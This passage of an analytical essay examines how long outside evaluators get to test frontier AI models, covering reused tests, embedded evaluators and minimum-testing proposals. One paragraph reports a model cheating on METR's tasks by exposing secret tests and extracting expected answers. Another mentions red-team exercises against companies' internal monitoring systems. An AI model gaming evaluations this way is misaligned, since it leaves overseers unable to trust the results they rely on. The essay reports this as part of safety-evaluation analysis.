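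It also covers only the safeguards. The Financial Times's complaint about fine-tuning concerned what models can do once someone deliberately trains them for harm, and a search for jailbreaks doesn't measure that. When OpenAI announced the general release of GPT-5.6, it described its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated tests. "Most extensive" could refer to the number of days or the amount of work.

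A third possibility is that each new model now differs less from the one before. GPT-4 had few precedents, but companies now release models every few months. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" and relied partly on its earlier finding that further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous. METR had about half as many working days with Codex-Max as with GPT-5, which fits this explanation.

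Anthropic has made similar judgements about several releases in 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, and that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. On chemical and biological tests, Claude Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1.

But a developer needs tests to establish that a step is small. A short test that missed a new ability would make the step look smaller and so seem to justify the short test. Small steps also add up. METR's best estimate was that Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks 2 hours 42 minutes long. Seven months later, even the lowest of METR's uncertain estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long.

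### New capabilities need new tests

The explanation based on reused tests has a weakness, which is that old tests save time only while they can still distinguish between models. OpenAI writes in its system card that it introduced its current tests for disallowed content because models were already doing so well on the earlier set that it could no longer measure progress. It also believes that HealthBench, a medical benchmark, is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise.

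METR had a worse problem with Sol, which cheated on an existing suite of software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. After METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

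Fixing this takes time with the model, because nobody knows how a model will cheat until it has tried the tasks. Three months later, METR's tasks for Opus 5.5 included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun (a constrained version of a public AI research competition) and a test of conceptual reasoning.

METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Some problems appear only in long use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the examples of swarms of models working together, long tasks and memory. It suggests that the minimum testing time should perhaps increase as models improve.

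Reuse and automation could therefore explain why routine checks take fewer days, but they are a much less convincing explanation for shorter testing of a model with new capabilities. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". When the judgment is less clear, a model needs more testing than its predecessor did, even if the developer can rerun all the old tests quickly.

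### What embedded evaluators would change

These comparisons all assume that an evaluator gets access to a model shortly before its release and then loses it. That may soon describe only part of outside evaluators' work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing them inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to do the same. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, could follow a model's development instead of only testing the result.

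Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. METR, in the highest tier, can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. SecureBio, in the lowest, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

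OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo is to have a team of six inside the company for four months, and argues that the agreements are welcome but fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

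When an evaluator is embedded in a lab, its access date is a weaker guide to how long it could test a particular model. Suppose Apollo's four months began on 16 November 2026 and OpenAI released a new model on 1 March 2027, having saved its first checkpoint on 1 February. Apollo would have been inside OpenAI for 105 days before the release, but could have tested that model for at most 28, and might have spent those days studying training data for a different one. Entering 105 days in the table would create the longest outside window since GPT-4, with no evidence that anyone had tested the new model for longer.

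METR already has overlapping windows of this kind. Its assessment of AI research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to the summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. That is 79 calendar days, or 57 weekdays, and includes METR's ten working days with Opus 5.5. In both the assessment and the testing, METR examined whether AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's research, so it probably knew more about Opus 5.5 than it could have learned from ten days of testing. But METR didn't spend the 57 days testing that model, and the assessment had begun a month before the September pledges.

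Other METR work has dates or lengths that could easily be mistaken for pre-release testing windows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an "Assessment Window" of 16 February to 16 March. That is 21 weekdays, one more than the EU code's benchmark, but the report covers the internal use of AI agents at four companies and isn't tied to a release. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring systems, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. METR also described its evaluations of o3 and GPT-5 as taking three weeks, so the source of any "three weeks" figure needs checking.

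Release may become a less useful end point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release to customers. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Financial Times's sources described the opposite in 2025, but OpenAI gives no testing dates, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

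annawang's proposal, published a week earlier, would require developers to test a model for a minimum period before they use it internally. The clock could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or one similar enough to represent it. The choice would matter as much as it does in reconstructing a window. If a similar rule with a 14-day minimum had applied to the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI would have met it counting from the first checkpoint METR received (15 days) and missed it counting from the final one (12 days).

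annawang prefers to start the clock when the developer files a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. The wait would begin at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90. Each filing would record a date for one exact version of the model, and if the auditor published it, outsiders would no longer have to work out which checkpoint a testing window refers to.
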